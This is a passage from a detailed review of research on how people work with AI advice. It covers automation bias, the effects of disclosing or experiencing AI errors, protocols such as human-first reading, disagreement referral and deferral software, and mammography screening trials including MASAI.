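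Collins suspects that the accuracy figures had no effect, because people tend not to react differently to numbers in that range, but that some of the wording may have mattered. Participants could hardly have noticed the difference in the practice rounds, since over eight applications the 75% AI would make two errors on average and the 85% AI would make 1.2. If the wording made people pay more attention, an employer could get the same effect by describing a good AI less favorably instead of buying a bad one. Collins proposes rerunning the experiment with the descriptions mixed, and expects the difference in accuracy to disappear but thinks the difference in time is more likely to remain.

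### Meeting the AI's errors first

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) varied what people saw the AI do instead of what they heard about it. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand, copying the kinds of mistakes that language models had made with such tables.

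The first three figures were all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven, three correct and four wrong, were the same for everyone. If seeing an AI fail makes people more careful, workers who started with three errors should have caught more of the four later ones.

Accuracy, missed errors and needless corrections were about the same in both groups. Overall, workers judged about two thirds of the seven figures correctly, which is not much better than the 57% they would have scored by rejecting every figure without looking.

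Beck and colleagues suggest that workers may have arrived with firm views about AI or judged each figure on its own. The task, as they describe it, also included no feedback, so a worker who overlooked the early errors would have seen three apparently correct answers and had no reason to become suspicious.

A bonus did not help either. Half of the workers could earn £0.75 on top of their £1.95 if they finished in the top 10% for accuracy. This is a weak test of the incentive models, because a worker with an average chance of winning could expect only about 7.5 pence. Workers did reject fewer figures when they had to type in the right one for each figure they rejected, so effort does seem to have mattered.

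The kind of error made much more difference than the order or the bonus:

- **Misspelt numbers**, such as two confused digits: workers caught 82%.
- **Numbers from the wrong place in the table**, such as another year: about 77%.
- **Numbers that broke the rules for what counts as a company's emissions**: 31%.

In one table the AI's figure was right, but only 21% of workers recognised this, which required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. The definition rules were at the bottom of every screen, so workers who missed the rule-based errors either did not read the rules or could not apply them. On average, workers spent almost the same time on right figures (55 seconds) as on wrong ones (54 seconds). If workers lacked the knowledge to recognise an error, a warning to look harder would probably not have helped much.

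Beck and colleagues had surveyed 1,230 of the workers a week earlier about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The link remained after adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

This result may not show that distrust improves checking, because the task favoured distrust. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so even a rejection made at random was more likely than not to be correct. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, rejecting more figures could easily have made sceptics less accurate. The workers' attitudes were also not randomly assigned, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, such as being more careful in general.

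### Being told and finding out

Telling people that an AI was unreliable changed how long they spent on the task in one experiment, while letting them encounter its errors had no measurable effect in the other. The tasks were different, so this could be a coincidence, but there are reasons to expect that being told an AI is unreliable affects people differently from seeing its errors.

Disclosing an AI's error rate informs everyone, but people learn from its errors only if they notice them. A worker who catches 82% of errors of one kind will probably notice two or three of the first three, while one who catches 31% will notice none of them about a third of the time. The workers who miss the most errors are therefore the least likely to learn from experience that the AI makes them. The clinic's doctors have the same problem with missed patients.

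But a disclosed rate does not show people which answers are wrong. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a language model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In one of their studies, participants read long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and then researched the questions online. After researching, they were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who has heard that an answer is probably right may look for reasons to believe it.

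An AI's early accuracy may affect how much people rely on it later. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. But no radiologists started with wrong suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the good start contributed. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes another study, in which the order of correct and wrong suggestions did not affect whether physicians accepted later ones, which agrees with Beck and colleagues'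 result.

Feedback, meaning telling people the right answer after each case, might combine the advantages of disclosure and experience, because it reveals errors they would otherwise miss and shows them which cases to worry about. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence in 74 earlier studies of people working with AI. Only 10 of these included groups that received such feedback. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

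Teams without feedback did worse than their better member by 0.17 standard deviations, and teams with feedback did better by 0.12, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers. In those studies, teams with feedback beat their better member by 0.30 standard deviations, and teams without it fell short by 0.31. An explanation may help mostly when people can find out whether it was any good.

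Berger and colleagues call this correlational because none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback. In the three studies for which they had data on individual cases, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely over time, but only when useful signals were available. If an AI's wrong answers look just like its right ones, people can learn from feedback how often it fails, but not which of its answers are wrong.

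### Doctors who receive wrong advice

An AI can also become less reliable without its users knowing. Qazi and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In mid-2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work on six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

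Half of the doctors received the six recommendations unaltered. The other half received them with deliberate errors that the researchers had put into three. Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor was in then scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw flawed ones scored 73.3%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and in 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the other half, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the affected cases.

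These doctors knew that language models make mistakes and had practised looking for them, but they did not know that this one had become much worse. They did not increase their scrutiny enough to make up for the errors. The trial did not test what they would have done if the researchers had disclosed the error rate, which is the situation Ferrario and colleagues have in mind.

The 14-point gap also mixes the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Doctors in the comparison group had good advice on all six cases, which may have raised their scores. If doctors with no AI would have scored 75%, most of the gap would come from good advice that the other group did not get, and very little from automation bias. If they would have scored 85%, nearly all of it would be harm from bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the two effects.

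*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI. This suggests that people do not always fall back on their own judgement when an AI fails.

### Why teams with a weaker AI seem to do better

Many more experiments measured how well the human, the AI and the team performed without varying the AI's quality. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than humans alone but 0.23 worse than the better of the human and the AI alone. The result depended strongly on whether the human or the AI was better.

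| | Team compared with the human alone | Team compared with its better member |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than the human | +0.74 | −0.54 |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 | +0.46 |

Teams with the stronger AI improved more over the human alone. The right-hand column, which people usually quote, makes a weak AI look better because it compares the team with the AI in the top row but only with the human in the bottom row.

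A simple model shows how this can happen without anyone changing their behaviour. Let h be the person's accuracy alone and r the AI's, and assume that their errors are independent. The person accepts a share p of the AI's useful corrections, where the person was wrong and the AI is right, and a share q of its harmful ones, where the person was right and the AI is wrong. The AI then changes the person's accuracy by

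p × (1 − h) × r − q × h × (1 − r)

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and accepts 60% of an AI's useful corrections and 20% of its harmful ones. With an AI that is right 65% of the time, the team is right about 77% of the time. This is called complementarity, because the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, the team is right about 83% of the time, which is less accurate than the AI alone. Switching from the stronger AI to the weaker one would therefore produce complementarity but lower the team's accuracy by about six percentage points.

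The weaker AI would be the better choice only if it made the person much more discerning. Even if this person rejected all its harmful corrections and still accepted 60% of the useful ones, the team would reach only about 82%. Scrutiny would also have to lead people to accept more of the useful corrections, but people who distrust an AI are more likely to accept fewer.

The pattern can also come from differences between people, with no difference in the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues discuss experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each task:

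| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The human-AI team achieved complementarity on the bird task but not on the fake-review task, although the AI was equally accurate on both. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If that is right, an organisation that wants complementarity should look for more skilled people. A worse AI would not have made the review-checkers better at recognising fake reviews.

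The newer meta-analysis, from October 2026, covers generative AI and hardly overlaps with the earlier set. In the experiments that also measured the AI alone, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams beat unaided humans by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger member, but not when the human was. This result is less favorable to a weak AI than the earlier ones were. Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains where humans and AI handled different parts of a task. In medicine, Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

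### Is there a minimum reliability?

If weaker AIs generally help less, a weak enough AI may do harm. In 2007 the psychologists Wickens and Dixon estimated that a diagnostic aid, such as an alarm or detection system, is worse than no aid if it is right less than about 70% of the time.

The formula above suggests why an estimate of this kind could hold in one set of experiments and fail in another. An AI improves a person's accuracy when

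r / (1 − r) > (q / p) × h / (1 − h)

Someone who accepts harmful corrections as readily as useful ones (q = p) benefits only from an AI that is more accurate than they are. People who can tell harmful corrections from useful ones can also benefit from an AI that is less accurate than they are.

| Person alone is right | Threshold if they accept useful and harmful corrections equally often | Threshold if they accept useful ones twice as often |
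|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 70% | 54% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |

A threshold of 70% is therefore about right for people who are right 70% of the time on their own and cannot tell good advice from bad. It would be too strict for Cabrera's review-checkers, who were right 55% of the time on their own, and too lenient for an expert. Correlated errors would also change the appropriate threshold.

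The recent experiments do not test the 70% figure well. Dell'Acqua's worse AI was just above 70% and raised accuracy by about 3 points. The AI suggestions in Beck and colleagues' experiment and the altered recommendations in Qazi and colleagues' trial were well below 70%, but neither study had a group that worked without AI.

An accuracy threshold is also a poor guide when one answer is much more common than the other. The imaginary clinic's AI is well over 70% accurate, yet nearly all of its alarms are false.

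At the other extreme, the AI in the coding benchmark that Khosravi and Huo cite was nearly useless alone but still helped people a great deal. Programmers can run code and see it fail, so they can avoid accepting many harmful suggestions. This can keep q low, and the threshold approaches zero as q does.

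## Experiments that vary the protocol

Doctors and court staff can rarely test an AI's suggestion as quickly as a programmer can run code, so they depend more on good rules for using the AI. Several research groups have kept the AI the same and changed those rules. Most of the AIs were about as accurate as their users or more accurate, so the results are better evidence about strong AIs than about weak ones.

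### Committing to an answer first

One rule is to hide the AI's answer until the person has recorded their own or some time has passed. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. Its use with AI goes back to a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) summarises the experiment as finding that users often deferred to the AI's suggestions, including wrong ones, unless the interface prompted them to deliberate. But users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance the most.

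Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's has worked less well for doctors. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) compared this human-first order, in which doctors could revise their diagnosis after seeing the AI's, with an AI-first order, in which they saw the AI's diagnosis together with the case.

In one experiment, 44 cardiology residents and specialists each read 20 electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The AI was right on 70% of them, which was better than the readers did. The researchers randomly assigned 21 readers to the human-first order and 23 to the AI-first order.

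| | Novices were right | Experts were right |
|---|---|---|
| Human first, before seeing the AI's answer | 45% | 66% |
| Human first, after seeing it | 63% | 68% |
| AI first | 83% | 82% |

The AI-first readers did much better than the human-first readers and scored about 12 points higher than the AI. Even if they accepted all of the AI's correct answers, they must have been right on at least two in five of the ECGs it got wrong.

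Cabitza and colleagues suggest that doctors who have already given a diagnosis tend to stick to it. This fits the reanalysis of seven studies by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, in which clinicians who had misread an ECG ended up with the right answer only 41% of the time when the AI was right. Committing first can stop a wrong AI from misleading a doctor, but it can also stop a right AI from correcting the doctor's mistakes. The second effect probably matters more when the AI is better than the doctor, as it was here, but it might not with a weak AI.

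The size of this gap may not be reliable. Nobody measured how well the AI-first readers did without the AI, so they may have been better readers to begin with. The AI was also simulated. The researchers chose which cases it got wrong, and they made its first five answers right so that readers would not start with a bad impression of it. The experiment therefore cannot show how often a real AI would get the same cases wrong as the readers, or how convincing its errors would be.

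The other experiment does not clearly support the AI-first order. Twelve radiologists each judged 240 knee MRI scans, again with a simulated AI. It was right on 80% of them, about the same as the radiologists alone. Each radiologist read half of the scans in each order. For half of the scans in each order, a heat map also highlighted the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI's answer. These are the averages over all 12 radiologists:

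| | Human first | AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 85% | 84% |
| AI's answer and heat map | 78% | 85% |

Cabitza and colleagues report that radiologists were more accurate overall in the AI-first order, but the order made almost no difference for scans without heat maps. In the human-first order, radiologists with a heat map were more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did slightly worse than before seeing any advice. None of the comparisons between individual conditions was statistically significant, which is not surprising with 12 people.

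Although their results favour the AI-first order, Cabitza and colleagues recommend human-first periods when a hospital introduces an AI and at regular intervals afterwards. The answers doctors record before seeing the AI's can show whether they are losing skill.

### Doing the whole job before seeing the AI

Kraft and colleagues tested a more demanding version of the human-first order. They asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark arousals, brief disruptions of sleep that show up in brain waves. Each scorer marked about three hours of recordings from each of four patients. For two patients, the scorers marked the whole recording without the AI and then went through it again with the AI's suggestions. For the other two, they had the suggestions from the start. In each pair, one recording came with explanations of the AI's suggestions and the other did not.

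| | AI from the start | AI as a later check |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 18 minutes | 38 minutes |
| With explanations | 36 minutes | 66 minutes |

The median time for the later check was about twice as long, and six of the eight scorers preferred to have the AI from the start. One of them said it made the work faster and increased their confidence.

The extra time may have improved the total counts, which matter because doctors use the number of arousals per hour of sleep in diagnosis. Scorers generally counted too few arousals, but the shortfall was about 24 percentage points smaller when the AI's help came later. The timing made no clear difference for individual arousals. Each condition used a different patient's recording, so the results may partly reflect which recordings were harder.

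Whether the AI helped depends on the standard used to judge it. Kraft and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of true arousals found with the share of marks that were correct. A perfect score is 1. The table covers the two recordings that people first scored alone.

| Standard | AI alone | Scorers alone | Scorers after checking with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
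| Marks from the clinic whose data trained the AI | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Consensus of human scorers | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The AI was far better than the scorers by the clinic's standard and helped them a lot, but by the consensus standard it was somewhat worse than they were and did not help. After checking with the AI, each scorer had on average about 13 more true arousals but about 34 more false ones. They rarely deleted their own marks. The AI seems to have moved them towards the clinic's way of marking without helping them tell its right suggestions from its wrong ones.

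The consensus is biased too, because Kraft and colleagues built it mainly from the scorers' own unaided marks, which favours those marks over any later changes. Also, no group went through the recordings a second time without the AI, so even the improvement measured against the clinic's standard might come partly from looking twice.

With the AI available from the start and no explanations, one scorer checked only the AI's suggestions, skipped the rest of the recording, and finished in five minutes. This scorer's count was the best of all eight in that condition because the AI happened to do well on that recording. By the consensus standard, the same scorer had the lowest F1 score of the eight, with or without the AI, so a manager who saw only the five-minute session would have overrated this way of working.

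### Sending disagreements to a second reader

In another protocol, the people making the judgements never see the AI's answers. A doctor reads a case, and a computer compares the doctor's answer with the AI's. If they agree, that answer is final. If they disagree, a second doctor reads the case without seeing either answer and gives the final answer. The first doctor never finds out about the disagreement. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) calls this protocol displacement and compares it with four alternatives.

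- **Foreclosure:** a doctor decides without any AI.
- **Replacement:** the AI decides alone.
- **Traditional:** the doctor sees the AI's answer first.
- **Inhibition:** the doctor answers first, then sees the AI's answer and may change the decision.

They used four sets of medical cases, including what appear to be the earlier ECG data and an expanded version of the knee MRI data. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

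| | Knee MRI | ECG | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 14 | 44 | 16 | 256 |
| Cases | 240 | 20 | 18 | up to 90 |
| Foreclosure | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| Replacement | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Traditional | 84% | 82% | – | – |
| Inhibition | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Displacement | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

(The paper also gives the endoscopy AI's accuracy as 80% and 84% in other places.)

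Displacement had the highest accuracy on three of the four tasks, although on the X-rays it was only a point ahead of inhibition. On the ECGs it was less accurate than the AI alone, probably because the readers who settled the disagreements were right only about half the time.

A short calculation shows why the protocol can work with a weak AI. Let h be the accuracy of each doctor and a the accuracy of the AI, and assume that there are two possible answers and that all errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first doctor and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second doctor is right too. Cabitza and colleagues' formula for this simplifies to

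accuracy = h + h(1 − h)(2a − 1)

The second term is positive whenever a is above one half, so under these assumptions any AI that is right more than half the time makes the process more accurate than a single doctor. In Cabitza and colleagues' example, doctors who are right 85% of the time could reach 90% with an AI that is right only about 70% of the time. The process doesn't require anyone to judge when to trust the AI, because nobody sees its answers.

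In screening, the formula has to hold separately for ill and healthy patients. The imaginary clinic's AI meets this condition for both groups, since it detects 70% of ill patients and clears 80% of healthy ones. With an ordinary doctor as the second reader, the clinic would find about 86 of its 100 ill patients and raise about 213 false alarms. One doctor alone would find 80 and raise 495 false alarms.

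In theory, the protocol also compares well with adding more human readings. In the knee data, doctors are right 76% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, displacement needs about 1,340 human readings per 1,000 cases and is right 87% of the time. If the hospital replaced the AI with a second doctor and sent disagreements to a third, it would need about 2,360 readings to be right 85% of the time. With only 1,340 readings, it could use this all-human protocol on about a quarter of its cases, and overall accuracy would rise only from 76% to 78%.

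However, real errors overlap. The formula predicts about 88% for the endoscopy videos, but the actual result was 85%. A tendency for the readers and the AI to be wrong about the same videos would explain the difference.

The larger problem is that nobody worked under this protocol. Cabitza and colleagues simulated it by picking a case and a reader at random and comparing the reader's recorded first answer with the AI's. If the two differed, they used another random reader's recorded answer. Recorded answers can't show how the protocol might change readers' behaviour. Real second readers would soon realise that every case they received was disputed, and might read it differently. Real first readers might take less care if they knew that someone else would settle disagreements.

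The simulation also makes the results look more certain than they are. Cabitza and colleagues based the margin of error for displacement on the number of simulated decisions, so they could have made it as small as they liked by running the simulation for longer, without adding any doctors or patients. With only 18 X-rays, a different selection of images could easily have changed the ranking.

A 2021 experiment had already recombined recorded answers in this way, using real AIs. Twelve radiologists judged 427 knee MRI scans. After the researchers left out the best and the worst, the remaining ten were right 81% of the time on average. The two AIs were right 82% and 85% of the time, and the stronger one outperformed all ten radiologists. When the weaker AI acted as the second reader and another radiologist settled disagreements, the resulting groups were more accurate than the stronger AI,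 so a hospital would have gained more from this protocol than from switching to the stronger AI.

The same experiment compared the five weaker radiologists with the five stronger ones. Groups of weaker radiologists that used majority voting were more accurate than groups of stronger radiologists that followed either the first radiologist or the AI, whichever was more confident. When both used majority voting, their accuracy did not clearly differ. But majority votes among radiologists without AI also improved accuracy, and most of that gain came from going from one reader to three. Part of the benefit therefore came from adding another person.

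### Letting software choose who decides

Displacement uses a second doctor to settle disagreements. DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* instead describes CoDoC, an add-on for an existing diagnostic AI that tries to predict whether the AI or a clinician is more likely to be right. CoDoC does not need access to the images.

To train CoDoC, a hospital supplies three facts about each past case: the AI's score from 0 (certainly healthy) to 1 (certainly ill), the clinician's reading, and the correct diagnosis from a biopsy or other follow-up. CoDoC learns how accurate the AI and the clinicians are at different scores. For a new patient, it uses the AI's score to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or defer to a clinician.

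An invented example with 1,000 past cases shows how this works:

| AI's score | Cases | AI was right | Clinicians were right | Who decides in future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 400 | 98% | 95% | AI |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 500 | 55% | 85% | Clinician |
| Above 0.9 | 100 | 80% | 90% | Clinician |

The AI alone is right in about 75% of these cases, the clinicians alone in 89.5%, and the combination in 90.7%. The combination also leaves the clinicians 400 fewer cases to read. The AI is confident in the last row too, but CoDoC defers there because the clinicians did better. This comparison avoids a problem with the earlier deferral arithmetic, where an AI can seem useful because it keeps cases that are easy for everyone.

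On a large set of past British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with commonly used clinical workflows, without missing any true positives. In separate simulations that sometimes let the AI act alone, CoDoC reduced the number of cases clinicians had to read by two thirds. DeepMind's announcement does not give the diagnostic AI's stand-alone accuracy, so these results do not show whether the method can compensate for a weak AI.

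All of this work used historical data, and DeepMind calls it theoretical. The clinicians in the records were doing their normal work, but with CoDoC they would see only the cases it passed on. That could change how carefully they read, and they might be less accurate on that mix of cases.

DeepMind also says training typically takes only a few hundred examples. That may be too few in screening. Among 300 unselected patients, the imaginary clinic would expect only three to be ill, so it could not learn how often the AI confidently clears an ill patient. It would need many more ill patients in the training data.

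### Giving people a shorter list

When an AI gives a short list of possible answers instead of one, researchers call the list a prediction set.

To build such a list, developers have the AI score every possible answer for past cases with known outcomes. They then choose a cut-off so that the answers above it include the right one in, say, 95% of cases. For each new case, the AI lists every answer above the cut-off. The list is short when one or two answers clearly score highest, and long when many answers have similar scores. An AI whose top answer is often wrong can therefore produce lists that usually contain the right one.

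Suppose a doctor choosing among ten diagnoses is right 80% of the time. An AI's top choice is right only 60% of the time, but 95% of its lists include the right diagnosis. If the doctor has to choose from the list, the overall accuracy is

0.95 × (accuracy when the list includes the right diagnosis)

The list helps only if the doctor chooses correctly more than about 84% of the time when the right answer is on it, because 0.95 × 0.84 is roughly 0.80. If removing wrong options raises that rate to 90%, the doctor with the list is right 85.5% of the time overall, more often than the doctor or the AI alone.

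In an experiment with 2,751 participants, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people did better when they had to choose from the list than when they were free to ignore it. A likely reason is that people cannot tell which lists are missing the right answer, so they also reject the list's answers when the right one is among them. The doctor may therefore do better when required to choose from the list, even though 5% of the lists do not contain the right answer.

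This protocol limits a weak AI's influence without anyone having to decide how much to trust it. If the AI's scores carry little information, its lists have to include almost every option to contain the right answer 95% of the time, so they barely restrict the doctor's choice. But the 95% is an average across all cases. The lists could include the right answer in 97% of cases of common diseases and only 60% of cases of a rare one, and a doctor who had to choose from the list could not correctly diagnose the other 40% of the rare cases.

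### Making the AI's answers easy to check

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) instead gave people the evidence for each recommendation. A default judgment is a ruling for one side because the other did not respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff have to find any defects in the creditor's paperwork themselves. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements.

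Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. The court should have refused judgment in about 4% because of serious defects and made a smaller award in 10%, while 32% needed corrections before judgment.

The AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model, searches the files for evidence on seven groups of requirements. It extracts relevant quotations and tables, confirms that they appear in the files, and then recommends whether to treat each requirement as satisfied. The reviewer can click on a quotation to see it highlighted on the original page.

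Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had up to 10 minutes for each of 12 cases. The results cover 204 case reviews in each group.

| | Students alone | AI alone | Students with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over the seven requirements | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Lowest accuracy on any requirement | 78% | 87% | 88% |
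| Highest accuracy on any requirement | 97% | 98% | 99% |

This is evidence about a strong AI, which was more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. Students with the AI were slightly more accurate than the AI on six of the seven, but Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant. The AI also reduced the average time per requirement by 26%, or about 13 seconds, which shortened each case from just under six minutes to a little over four. Students without the AI typically had time left, so the time limit does not explain most of their errors.

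The AI's accuracy figures imply that roughly 100 of its 1,428 recommendations were wrong, and the students corrected more than half of those. The students made about 90 errors in total, so around 40 or more must have come from rejecting correct recommendations. In some cases, students accepted a wrong recommendation about a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly.

For the people being sued, average accuracy matters less than whether reviewers find the defects. In 18 of the reviews in each group, the creditor had asked the court for more than its original complaint allowed. Students without the AI noticed this in 11 reviews, and students with it in 17. Students without the AI found 8 of 11 defects that should have stopped the judgment, and students with it found 9. For problems with the debtor's address, students found 13 of 19 without the AI and 12 with it. The last two differences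 are too small to mean much.

The largest gains came on requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact. Students made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance of the debt at the time the original lender wrote it off, and 47% fewer when checking the date of the last payment. Reading a highlighted sentence takes much less time than finding it, so the quotations may have helped students check the AI's answers, much as running the code helps the programmer. But every student who had the AI also had the quotations, so the experiment cannot show how much the quotations contributed. Quotations are less useful when the AI reports that a document is missing, because a reviewer has to search the whole file to confirm that.

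## Trials and routine use in medicine

Breast screening has a longer record than any of these experiments, because hospitals have used detection software on mammograms since the late 1990s. Both the software and the rules for using it have changed since then.

### The older mammography software

The early software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), marked suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. The FDA approved it in 1998, and American radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms by 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

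According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the FDA requires radiologists to interpret the images before they see the software's marks, and they must not drop a finding of their own because the software failed to mark it. CAD could therefore add to a radiologist's suspicions but not remove any. The same limit keeps the imaginary clinic's AI from sending ill patients home.

The software made too many marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women. All of the mammograms had originally passed as normal, but 31 of the women later turned out to have interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds. The software made an average of 2.8 marks per woman. It marked something in 82% of the women without cancer, and it marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 women who had it.

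With CAD, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of their readings of women with cancer, up from 32%. They also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings, up from 17%, and all 19 radiologists showed an increase. If those changes carried over to ordinary screening, where about 5 women in 1,000 have a cancer to find, radiologists using CAD would find one more cancer for every 2,000 women and recall about 140 more healthy women. The real ratio would differ, since someone had already missed each of these cancers once, and the radiologists recalled far more women than they would in practice.

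Early results from routine use looked better. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists found 19.5% more cancers with CAD, while the recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. On their own, the radiologists found 41 of the 49 cancers, and the software marked 40. The 49 could not include a cancer that both had missed, so the very small apparent overlap in their errors may be an underestimate.

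Freer and Ulissey's radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks, so they were hardly copying it. But at 2.8 marks per woman, rejecting 97.4% still means accepting about 7 marks per 100 women. Some of those marks would be on women the radiologist was going to recall anyway, but a low acceptance rate can still add many recalls when there are so many marks.

Larger comparisons were unfavorable to CAD. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* describes a study by Fenton and colleagues of American community clinics between 1998 and 2002, in which radiologists were less accurate overall with CAD than without it. A 2011 study found that CAD led to more recalls without finding more of the cancers or finding them at an earlier stage. Both studies compared clinics that had chosen CAD with clinics that had not, so other differences between the clinics may have contributed to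 these results. In 2008, while the dispute was still open, Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues predicted in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* that CAD would become more important if its designers dealt with some neglected problems.

CAD is an awkward precedent for Ferrario and colleagues' argument. The process seems to have got worse with CAD, even though users knew the software was poor, the rules limited its influence, and radiologists scrutinised nearly every mark it made.

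### The Swedish trial

The next generation of software learned from large collections of mammograms. The best evidence about it comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites either to AI-supported screening or to the European standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

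In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many people read it.

| AI's score | Readers | Further rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | one radiologist | no marks on the image |
| 8 or 9 | one radiologist | AI marks suspicious spots |
| 10 | two radiologists | AI marks suspicious spots |
| Top 1% of risk | two radiologists | recall the woman unless the finding is an obvious false alarm |

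Radiologists saw the AI's score from the start but were told to switch on its marks only after reading the images. They could refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists reviewed it and decided together. The AI determined whether a second radiologist would read a woman's images, but it could not clear or recall her. About 93% of women did not get a second reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added two years of follow-up, when cancers missed by screening tend to appear. The interval cancer counts in the last row come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

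| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings than those in the control group and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group, so the trial compared using AI with using extra human work. Most studies of human-AI teams lack this comparison.

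The trial was designed to rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers, and it narrowly did so. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the follow-up result is weaker than some headlines suggest. ecancer, for example, presents it as a 12% reduction.

The rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared during the next two years. Two random groups of nearly equal size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the gap. The rest would be cancers still undetected in the control group, some of which would surface at a later screening and some of which might never have harmed anyone. Hernström and colleagues partly answer the worry about harmless cancers.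 Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue did not increase.

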